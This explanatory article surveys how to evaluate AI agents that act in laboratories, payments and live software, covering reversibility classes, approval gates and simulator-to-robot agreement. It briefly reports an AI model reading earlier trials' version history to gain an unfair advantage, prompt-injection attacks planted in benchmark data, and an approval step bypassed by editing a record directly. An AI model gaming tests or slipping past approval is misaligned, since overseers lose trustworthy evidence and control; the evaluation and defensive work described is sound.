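# Evaluating AI agents whose real-world actions are costly, physical or irreversible

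## Why some agents cannot be tested by letting them act

An AI agent chooses and carries out actions through tools, software or machines. Developers test most agents on files, web pages and databases, where they can undo any changes after each attempt. Some agents move robots, run laboratory instruments, spend money or change the servers behind a live service. A failed test can break equipment, lose funds or destroy data, so operators often cannot test these agents by letting them act. Evaluators then have to rely on imitations of the real setting and on actions that are stopped before they take effect, with a few real attempts to check the results.

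### A chemical screen

A chemistry group might want to know which of six oxidants makes the most dye from a given starting material. It asks an agent to order the reagents, edit the script that controls the measuring instrument, and have a robot arm carry the plate of samples across the bench. Real systems already do parts of this. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt et al., 2026) describes an agent that chose and interpreted measurements in such an oxidant screen, using a real LC-MS, an instrument that separates a mixture and measures the masses of its molecules. The wider field is called self-driving laboratories, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines as systems that autonomously select, execute and analyse physical experiments within a set domain.

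Ordering chemicals is the first step that can be hard to undo. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) points out that "TEA" can mean triethylamine or triethanolamine. The two differ in molecular weight and price. An agent that orders the wrong chemical or pack size has committed the money once the supplier accepts the order. Cancelling within the hour may cost nothing. A week later, the group may get a refund, but it has still lost the week, and few suppliers will take back an opened bottle.

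A mistake in the control script is easier to make and harder to find. Some errors are absurd enough for people to catch. OpenAI's GPT-5 specified a negative volume of water while designing protein experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. Technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But an injection of 20 microlitres where the method calls for 2 is harder to notice, because 20 is a plausible volume. The instrument still runs and every well yields a reading, but the detector may saturate on the strongest samples, which are the ones the group is looking for.

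Restoring the old script takes seconds if the group keeps versions. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), an account of an agent-assisted instrument for observing fruit fly development, recommends reviewing and versioning changes to any code that produces a measurement. But restoring the script does not refill the wells. In Liu and colleagues' screen, each reaction had a volume of 0.2 millilitres, which ten draws of 20 microlitres would use up.

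The arm can do the most damage in the least time. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off, the plate falls and the whole screen spills on the floor, including the oxidants. If the arm comes in too low, it can bend the instrument's needle. Letting go is also hazardous. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an agent that develops robot skills both in simulation and on the real machine, where the robot has to disengage without excessive force or torque.

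Repeating the run does not restore the laboratory to its original state. The second run starts with less reagent, an instrument that has processed one more bad batch, and an arm whose calibration may have shifted in the collision. If the results differ, the chemists cannot easily tell whether the difference came from the agent or the laboratory.

### What an ordinary benchmark needs

The usual test of an agent is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them. Each attempt at a task is a trial, which starts from set conditions and is scored by the tester for success, progress or harm. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scoring logic a grader and the final state of the environment the outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

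*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. It contains working imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, each with its own small database. The test program saves a snapshot of the databases before a task. The agent then reads mail, moves files or edits documents, and a script scores it by comparing the databases before and after, with negative marks for harm such as forwarding confidential data. Restoring the snapshot gives the next trial the same starting point.

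The design depends on an environment that resets, tasks that are practical to run many times, and a program that can score the runs. Repetition matters because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, so one success is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

The chemical screen runs on live hardware, which nobody can reset or replicate at scale, as Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*. Instruments also keep their state across runs, their responses drift, and wrong commands can damage samples or the hardware. The group cannot easily repeat the screen either, because it has only one plate and one instrument. Scoring can be partly automated. A script can read the size of a peak, but a chemist may have to decide whether the peak belongs to the dye or to an impurity, and comparing results with a database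 will not reveal a slightly bent needle.

Agents that work only in software have the same problem when that software is live. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) rules out production tools for large-scale testing because they limit request rates, expose real customers' data to unintended changes, and often have no isolated test environment.

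Without a reset, the trials also stop being independent. Anthropic warns that leftover files or cached data can make several trials fail for the same reason, or can inflate the agent's results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. A software team can clear such leftovers between runs, but wear on a laboratory's equipment carries over to later trials.

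### Expensive, dangerous, unrepeatable

A trial may be expensive, it may be dangerous, and it may change the environment for the next trial. These problems call for different remedies.

Expense is the simplest reason some agents cannot be tested by letting them act. Each run of a laboratory screen, for example, uses reagents, instrument hours and a day of someone's work, and costs about the same whether the agent does well or badly. Testers can run more trials if they have more money. Otherwise they have to choose trials carefully and use statistics to work out how many are needed to support a given claim.

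When an agent's actions are dangerous, the harm depends on what goes wrong. Most sweeps of the arm do no damage, but a bad one can destroy the instrument or a technician's hand. A bigger budget pays for more trials, and each trial is another chance of an accident. Accidents are the outcome that matters most, but testers want to avoid them, so direct evidence about them will always be scarce. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the risk to the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", which are what its design enables it to do, such as choosing and chaining its own tools.

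Even a trial that is neither costly nor dangerous can change the conditions for the next one. In scanning tunnelling microscopy, for example, a metal tip is used to image a surface, and the tip's last few atoms determine the quality of the picture. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* that operators recondition a poor tip with a voltage pulse or a controlled touch against the sample. Either can sharpen the tip, dull it or make it pick up a cluster of atoms, and nobody can know beforehand which will happen. The operator cannot see the end of the tip directly and has to infer its condition from the images. A tester comparing two agents cannot give both the same starting tip, because the second agent gets the tip as the first one left it. The tester can measure the starting state before each trial,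 alternate the order of the agents or fit a new tip, but none of these restores the exact state the first agent started with.

Much therefore depends on whether an earlier state can be restored. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five levels of reversibility and sets three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever is acting must already have the power to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The edited control script meets all three requirements until the instrument runs it, while the reagent order fails the third once the supplier has received it.

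Rollback restores the state that existed before an action. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect without erasing it. An action is irreversible if neither the agent nor its operator can roll it back or adequately compensate for it. People will disagree about what counts as adequate. Partnership on AI, for example, lists financial transactions as irreversible, but a prompt refund makes up for many mistaken purchases.

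### Ways around the live trial

Several methods replace the live trial, shrink it or make it easier to survive. In the chemical screen they would look like this:

- A simulator is a program that imitates an environment, so that the arm can drop a thousand virtual plates at no cost in glassware.
- A digital twin is a simulator of one particular installation that its operators keep in step with the current state, down to where the plate stands this morning.
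- A dry run computes and shows what an action would do without carrying it out, for instance a completed order form that goes nowhere.
- A rehearsal on a copy carries out the action for real on a duplicate of the live system, such as the new script on a spare instrument with water in the wells.
- Rollback brings back the previous script after a bad edit.
- A test with small real stakes lets the agent place a real order under a low spending cap.
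- A human checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to approve, change or refuse an action.
- In shadow mode the agent receives live inputs and the operator logs its decisions without executing them, while a chemist runs the actual screen.
- A staged rollout widens the agent's authority or operating area step by step, with conditions for each step.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows on the code-hosting service, distinguishes dry runs from rehearsals. A dry run previews what the workflow would do. Only a rehearsal, which makes real writes to a non-production target, shows whether the writes work, including any problems with permissions or clashes between simultaneous changes. GitHub calls this rehearsal "shadow evaluation", but it is unrelated to shadow mode.

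### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and how it performs in reality. In robotics the thing under test is usually a policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less, and measure the gap as

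|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The performance gap is the difference between how well a policy performs in simulation and how well it performs on the real robot. It differs from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments themselves. No simulator removes the reality gap, but a policy that tolerates the mismatch can still perform about equally well in both environments. Another policy can score highly in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors and then fail on the real robot.

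For example, the sample plate's mass depends on how full the wells are, and its friction against the gripper depends on wear and any spilled solvent. Aljalbout and colleagues note that such properties are hard to measure precisely and can change over time. A policy trained with the wrong mass may overshoot the instrument's tray, and one trained with a crude model of contact may let the plate slip, even though the grasp held every time in simulation.

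The gap exists in software as well. Payment companies give developers a "sandbox", an imitation of the live service in which no money moves. Amazon's *Differences between environments* lists differences between the sandbox and live versions of its Amazon Pay checkout service. An authorized charge expires after two days in the sandbox and after thirty in live use. The sandbox cannot show the buyer's screens for a declined payment or an extra identity check. Some checks on delivery settings run only in the sandbox, so live purchases can go through despite an error in the merchant's integration. A purchasing agent can meet a simulated decline in the sandbox, but the checkout comes back as cancelled, so the agent would not see the page for handling a declined payment until a payment was declined on a real order.

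Using recorded data makes simulated instruments more realistic, but they still differ from real ones. Cai and colleagues' virtual instruments respond to an agent's commands mostly by interpolating measurements from real experiments. They do not yet reproduce every effect seen on a live instrument, including drift, which is part of what makes real instruments hard to operate.

### Evaluation and safeguards

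An evaluation estimates how an agent will behave, while a safeguard limits the damage when it behaves badly. A simulator score is only an evaluation because it doesn't prevent any damage. A force limit in a robot arm's motors is a safeguard, and it works even if nobody knows how often the agent would have hit an instrument. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends placing travel ranges, speed limits and interlocks in firmware or the control system wherever possible, because an instrument-control agent is a fallible operator, not a safety controller. Partnership on AI's real-time failure detection is also a safeguard, since it halts the agent or calls in a person when something looks wrong.

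Mixing up the two leads to bad decisions. An operator might remove the force limit because the agent scored well in simulation, or decide that the agent is careful because a month passed without an accident while the limit was in place. The limit may have prevented accidents during that month, so the record is poor evidence of care unless someone counted how often the limit was triggered.

Dry runs and human checkpoints can prevent harm while providing evidence about the agent. In GitHub's *Staged Mode*, a workflow runs in full, but the system shows a detailed preview of each write instead of performing it. The live project doesn't change, and its maintainers get a record of the agent's decisions to judge. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory agent with a simple checkpoint. Operations that only read run automatically, and every operation that changes something needs the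 user's explicit approval. Each refusal blocks a step that the user thinks is mistaken and adds to the evidence about the agent. If the user rejects one in ten of the operations that need approval, that is a rough estimate of how often the agent proposes a bad one.

The estimate is rough because the chemist will miss some errors, and because what gets past a checkpoint depends on both the agent and the person. Tests can also leave out the checkpoint. In Cai and colleagues' laboratory design, a person must approve each instrument command that changes a setting, but their benchmark grants consent automatically so that trials can run unattended. Its scores therefore measure the agent with less supervision than it would have in the laboratory.

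Safeguards fail too, so they need their own evaluation. In Liu and colleagues' system, a researcher approves the limits of a campaign in advance, including the number of injections. During the oxidant screen, the researcher wanted to raise that number, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The new limit was entered directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* warns that a script could similarly bypass the controls in the agent's tools by opening its own connection to the equipment.

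A test of the agent's chemistry would reveal neither weakness. To find them, the tester has to try to trigger the safeguard on purpose by sending the arm an out-of-range command while the gripper is empty, slipping a wrong reagent into the orders awaiting approval, and pressing the emergency stop in the middle of a run. The tester should count false alarms as well as misses, because poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who have to respond to it, as Partnership on AI notes.

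## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An operator can rely on rollback or compensation for only some actions, and has to know which ones before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a rule for how freely the agent may act in each. The last column of the table applies these classes to the chemical screen.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Step in the chemical screen |
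|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Act | Read a finished measurement |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit the control script before the instrument runs it |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable state | Ask, or use an approved budget | Order a reagent that the supplier takes back for a fixed fee |
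| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Move the plate or inject a sample |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act alone | Use up a sample that nobody can replace |

R1 has the strictest test because it requires all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back, and no outsider involved. An audit log can provide the full record without meeting the other two conditions. R2 allows a leftover difference as long as the person responsible accepts it and knows the cost.

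An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. Calls that the software doesn't recognise count as R4, as does deliberately sending content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An operator can lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but only if the software confirms the copy before the edit.

### Sorting the chemical screen

The reagent order can't be R1 once the supplier has received it. It is R2 if the group knows the cancellation fee and has accepted it in advance, and R3 if someone has to call the supplier and argue for a refund.

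The scheme puts changes of physical state in R3, so the plate and the injection both go there. Chemists could reasonably disagree about the injection, because its class could depend on the sample even when the command sent to the instrument is the same. If the group has a litre of stock solution, it can easily refill the well, and the injection looks like R2. If the well holds the last of a patient's tissue extract, the injection is R4.

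The classes also help a tester decide which trials can run on the real system. The tester can run R0 and R1 actions live and restore the old state between trials. Trials of R2 actions need a budget. For R3 and R4 actions, most of the evidence has to come from simulators, dry runs and the other substitutes.

### Reagents, contamination and bent tools

The scheme was built for software, and it fits physical work less well in several ways. A class describes what happens when a call succeeds as requested, so it leaves out malfunctions. It covers an injection of 20 microlitres where the method needs 2, since the instrument does what the script tells it, but not a dropped plate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of agents that act through machines, gives the example of a door that may not have closed even though the motor command was sent. Many of the accidents that a robot's operator worries about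 happen between the command and the result, where the command's class is little help.

Once reagents are consumed, a lab cannot restore an earlier state, even if it recorded the contents of each well to the microlitre. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) states that "Physical systems are not Git repositories", referring to the standard tool for keeping versions of software. After a collision or a shipment, people can only act to repair or compensate for what happened.

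If the needle contaminates one sample with a trace of the last, nobody has a measurement of how clean the needle was before, and perhaps nobody notices. Rinsing may fix it, but the chemist needs a blank run to find out. The damage also grows with every sample that follows, so a reversibility class assigned when the agent sends the command can't account for it.

A needle that flexes slightly springs back, but one pushed further stays bent, so a small change in one number can make a harmless action permanent. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) therefore treats reversibility as a continuous setting of a simulated environment. In one task, a robot arm repositions a cube on a table, and the experimenters vary how close the target is to the edge. Policies trained without outside resets ended with the cube out of reach in 10% of runs at the safest setting and 95% at the most dangerous.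 Adding a shelf just below the edge cut that rate to zero. Cubes left the table as often as before, but the arm could now reach them.

They also tested a safety layer that takes over when recovery looks unlikely. In a harder version of the task, where the cube starts near the edge and is already sliding, the layer predicted falls very accurately but couldn't stop them. At one dangerous setting, about 95% of cubes fell with or without the layer, because the arm couldn't reach round to block them. A warning about an irreversible state only helps if it comes while the agent can still avoid that state.

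Shaik and Venkataraman could label states reliably because a simulator can save a state, try every recovery routine and then restore the original. Real robots can't do that, so a laboratory that rates its own actions has to rely on judgement or on a simulator, which introduces errors.

### How far to trust the ratings

Even for software, the ratings are mostly judgements. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance, and because the figures count tools, they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

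Model Context Protocol (2026) defines four yes-or-no hints that tool makers can use to describe whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. None of the hints covers whether an action can be undone. A missing hint defaults to the cautious answer, and software should distrust hints from untrusted servers.

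Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could verify a comparison. The result differed from their own rating for 118 tools, about a quarter, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. The 13 R2 tools among the 481 were bound to differ, because no combination of hints translates to R2. For 20 tools, the hints would let the agent proceed where the ratings call for approval, and for 41 the reverse is true.

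Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, gave ratings for 148 and matched the registry on 75, or 51%. The match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because nobody had a set of correct answers to show which rating was wrong when the two differed. The reviewer was a co-author who mostly approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system, and at least one proposal overlooked a tool's option to write a file. The sample was also weighted towards difficult cases, with every R1 and R2 tool but only 34 of the 333 in R0. Reweighting the results to the registry's mix would raise the match rate to about 74%.

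The review and the registry disagreed most about R1 tools. They matched on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but on only one of 31 in R1. The other 30 all moved up, mainly to R2 and R3. Disagreements about R1 matter most because it is the highest class in which the agent may act without asking. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences to assumptions about who might have seen a change, who can reverse it, and whether to count possible failures.

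### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi tested what a gate based on the classes would do by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The runs came from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They only marked where the gate would have paused for approval and did not rerun any agent.

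The tested gate also tracks what the agent has done in the session. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination. A label on a single tool can't capture this because, as Model Context Protocol notes, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can use.

The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29. A simple rule of asking for approval before every write caught 18, and a rule that asked only about high-severity actions caught nine. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate made 1,904 approval requests, only slightly more than the simple rule's 1,895.

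But all 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, their gate caught 18 attacks with 1,891 requests, almost the same as asking before every write. In these runs, the five classes themselves added very little protection and didn't reduce interruptions.

### Undoing an action without losing later work

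A rating of R1 or R2 is a claim that some recovery procedure works, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several of these claims by carrying out the recovery. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the current file with the versions before and after the agent's edit, removed only the agent's change. When the agent and the second writer had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

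Git stores work as a series of commits, and the usual way to undo a commit is to step back by one. In the Git tests, if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. Undoing a commit made during a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way, so the R1 rating for that tool needs a condition.

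In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also destroyed the added row. A check that compares only the states before and after would pass this recovery. Another tool saved its changes permanently before reporting back, so a later rollback command could not undo them. Reversing the change worked only when the testers had saved the old values beforehand, and their procedure made no change if someone had since edited the same row.

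Closing a browser tab can't be assigned to a single class, because whether it can be undone depends on the setting. When the testers closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, they could recover the text by reopening the tab in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, so these results aren't a fair comparison between them.

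A laboratory script has the same weakness as the text file. If a colleague corrects a calibration constant after the agent's bad edit, restoring yesterday's version undoes both changes, and the next plate runs with the wrong constant. The later section on software infrastructure covers systems that make such rollbacks safer by grouping changes into transactions.

### Looking for a way back before acting

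Waghmare and Sufi look up a rating that someone has written in advance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have software search for a recovery sequence before each call that would change something. A person first writes down, for every tool, which other tool reverses it, which one compensates for it and at what loss, and which effects are final. The software combines these entries into a candidate sequence π and scores each step u between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores w, the writer's confidence in the entry. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), and a final effect scores 0. The sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

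φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

Suppose rebooking a flight compensates for a mistaken change with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. It scores 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. If the agent's plan also includes emailing a certificate, the score drops to 0 and the software rejects the plan.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom service, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and service area. Task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger models' scores fell. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

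One of their checks makes it less clear why the scores rose. When they removed every kind of recovery except exact reversal, which no airline tool had, the software blocked nearly every change. The weak model they tested still gained 0.087 points, against 0.080 with the full search. A weak agent that makes many bad bookings may score better just because something stops it from booking. The search also never carries out the recovery it finds, so a wrong entry in the hand-written list would go unnoticed, as the unconditional R1 rating for Git commits did until someone tested it.

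### Changing the plan halfway

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions for a different purpose, which is to help an agent cope when the user changes their mind during a task. Its four classes are idempotent (which the paper uses to mean that the action has no external effects), reversible, compensable and irreversible. The paper concludes that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action already taken, someone has to pay for the compensation. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, no plan can fully satisfy the instruction. This conclusion follows directly from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on how accurately the actions are labelled.

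Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and plans again. In one task, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight earlier steps and compensated for the proposal. In the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3, the method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, with similar quality scores (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). The tools were simulated and already labelled by class, so the experiment did not test the labelling that Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer had trouble with.

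The two schemes classify sent messages differently. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), which sorts the actions of agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi classify an email to an outsider as R4. Each classification makes sense for its scheme's purpose. A second email can tell guests that a dinner has moved outdoors, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. An operator who borrows a scheme should check what decisions its designers meant it for.

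### Reversible actions can still do serious harm

Kang and colleagues' software blocked 1,745 calls, and in retail the ones it blocked most were returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Customers often have good reason to want these. The software refused them because they have effects outside the shop's records, regardless of whether they do any harm.

Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much harm it does. Suppose a purchasing agent charges a customer's card £2,000 by mistake and refunds it in full the next day. The charge is R2 because the refund is a known remedy at a bounded cost, so under the suggested rules the agent could have made it from an approved budget without asking. But if the customer's rent payment bounced overnight, the refund doesn't repair that. A thank-you email to a supplier is R4 because it can't be taken back once the supplier has read it, so it has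 to wait for a person, although it hardly matters to anyone.

Waghmare and Sufi draw a boundary around the effects that count when deciding whether an action can be undone, and leave severity to a separate assessment. One could object that a charge that cost someone their rent was never undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues along these lines that people should describe undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a release. That is good advice for consequences that someone can list beforehand. But if every consequence counted, every action would be irreversible, because the customer never gets the lost day back, and the classes would no longer distinguish between actions.

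An operator therefore has to set limits for both. The budget for R2 purchases should depend on the refund fee and on how much damage a wrong charge can do before the refund arrives. The thank-you note needs explicit authorization because, under the scheme, an operator can't lower the class of a message to outsiders. In the laboratory, solvent vapour clears within an hour but can still put a technician in hospital, whereas a permanent scratch on the bench doesn't matter.

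## How well simulated robot tests predict real performance

If a robot arm mishandles a sample plate, the mistake is hard to undo, so a laboratory would want most of its evidence about the arm to come from simulation. Roboticists have tested how reliable such evidence is by running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot. The policies that did better in simulation usually did better on the real robot too, but the simulated success rates were sometimes too high or too low by 30 percentage points or more.

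### Scoring a policy in simulation

Most of the policies in these studies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. To test one in simulation, researchers first rebuild the real scene in software. Li, Hsu and colleagues did this for two common robot set-ups in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) and called the result SIMPLER. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects. They also replayed commands recorded on the real arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a drinks can that the real one had picked up.

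Real and simulated objects have to start in matching places. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared a low-cost tabletop arm with a simulation of it, and used an overhead camera to line up the real objects with the outlines of the simulated ones. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) drew each object's starting positions from a grid of 25. It matched the area the grid covered but not always the exact positions, so that its conclusions wouldn't depend on a few particular spots.

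The simulator renders what the robot's cameras would see, the policy returns a command, and the simulator computes where the arm and the objects end up. This loop repeats until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so a program can score the run. In Hickok's "next to" task, the robot has to place the target object within two inches of another named object and leave it there for five seconds. It fails if any other object moves more than an inch. On the real table, the operator applies the same rules.

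Finally, the researchers run the same policies on the real robot and compare the two sets of scores. Checking a simulator therefore requires real trials. The simulator reduces the need for them later, when someone scores a new policy in simulation and trusts that simulated and real scores still agree.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose policy i succeeds in a share xᵢ of its real trials and a share yᵢ of its simulated ones. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely these pairs of scores fit a straight line:

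r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average real and simulated scores. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, the researchers look at every other policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. They then average over the N policies:

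MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · w(i, j)

The term w(i, j) is 1 if the two policies rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. The best possible MMRV is zero.

Three invented simulators show what these measures capture:

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 75% | 10% |
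| Policy C | 30% | 10% | 55% | 30% |
| r | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Simulator 1 ranks the policies correctly, so its MMRV is zero. The real scores are 0.3 above, equal to and 0.3 below their average, and the simulated scores are 0.2 above, equal to and 0.2 below theirs. The numerator of r is 0.06 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.12 and the denominator is √(0.18 × 0.08) = 0.12, so r is exactly 1, even though every simulated success rate is 20 to 40 points too low. Simulator 2 also has an MMRV of zero and an r of 1, but all its success rates are too high. Simulator 3 swaps B and C, which differ by 30 points in reality, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20.

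Li and colleagues introduced MMRV because Pearson's r can be misleading on its own. A curved relationship lowers r even when the simulator ranks the policies correctly, and r can swing widely on small differences when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orderings, so a swap between two nearly equal policies counts the same as a swap between a good policy and a useless one.

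### Three kinds of simulator

A physics simulator computes motion from mass, friction and contact forces, and renders images from three-dimensional models. It works much better for rigid objects than for soft ones. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) set up a rope-threading task in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot simulator, representing the rope as a jointed chain. The simulated scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the real ones. They could not simulate a plush toy at all because the simulation was too unstable.

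Their own simulator reconstructs the scene from camera images using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can redraw from any viewpoint. They scanned the workspace with a phone and adjusted the colours to match the robot's cameras. They modelled each soft object as a set of masses joined by springs, and fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling the object. The correlation rose to 0.90 for the rope, and reached 0.94 for packing the toy and 0.92 for pushing a T-shaped block. Both the images and the physics mattered, since the correlation fell to 0.53 on the block task without the colour adjustment and to 0.69 on the toy task when every spring had the same stiffness.

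Roboticists often call a reconstructed scene like this a digital twin, although it may show the workspace only as it was on the day of the scan.

A learned world model is a neural network that generates the next video frame from recent frames and the robot's next command, without explicitly representing objects or forces. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report a strong correlation between performance in such a model and real performance on tasks that included ropes and piles of loose objects. They first trained one network to compress camera images into codes and turn the codes back into images, then trained a second to predict the next code from earlier codes and the robot's actions. Small errors can build up because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so they added noise to the earlier codes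 during training to make the second network tolerate such errors. The model ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card.

The highest correlation for a world model comes from Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*. They took the opening camera images from trials on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests, and ran eight policies from those images in a video model for 30 seconds at a time. The AI model GPT-4o rated the progress in each of the 4,186 generated videos from 0 to 5. The ratings correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and the whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics chip.

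Jeon and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.970 is based on progress ratings, so it is limited evidence about success rates. They gave partial credit because an object can vanish from the generated video and turn a good attempt into a failure. When they scored only success or failure, the correlation fell to 0.922. They also edited the opening images to look like spacecraft, mines and other extreme places, and the correlation was still 0.970. Nobody had run the robots in those places, so they compared the results with the ordinary leaderboard. The test shows that new scenery barely changed the simulated ranking, but not how the policies would rank in a real mine.

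Released world models also often predict success for attempts that failed in reality, according to work by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) that Hickok cites.

### Errors in both directions

Hickok ran five policies from the same 45 starting layouts in simulation and on a real robot arm. None had been trained on real data from that set-up. One was an agent that used code written by a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to move and place objects, and used Galaxea 0.5, another of the five policies, to grasp them.

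| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, so MMRV is zero, and r is 0.90. But every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. The simulator also predicted results on individual layouts poorly. Depending on the policy, the simulated and real attempts had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time. Of the 67 mismatches, 57 were successes in simulation and failures on the real arm.

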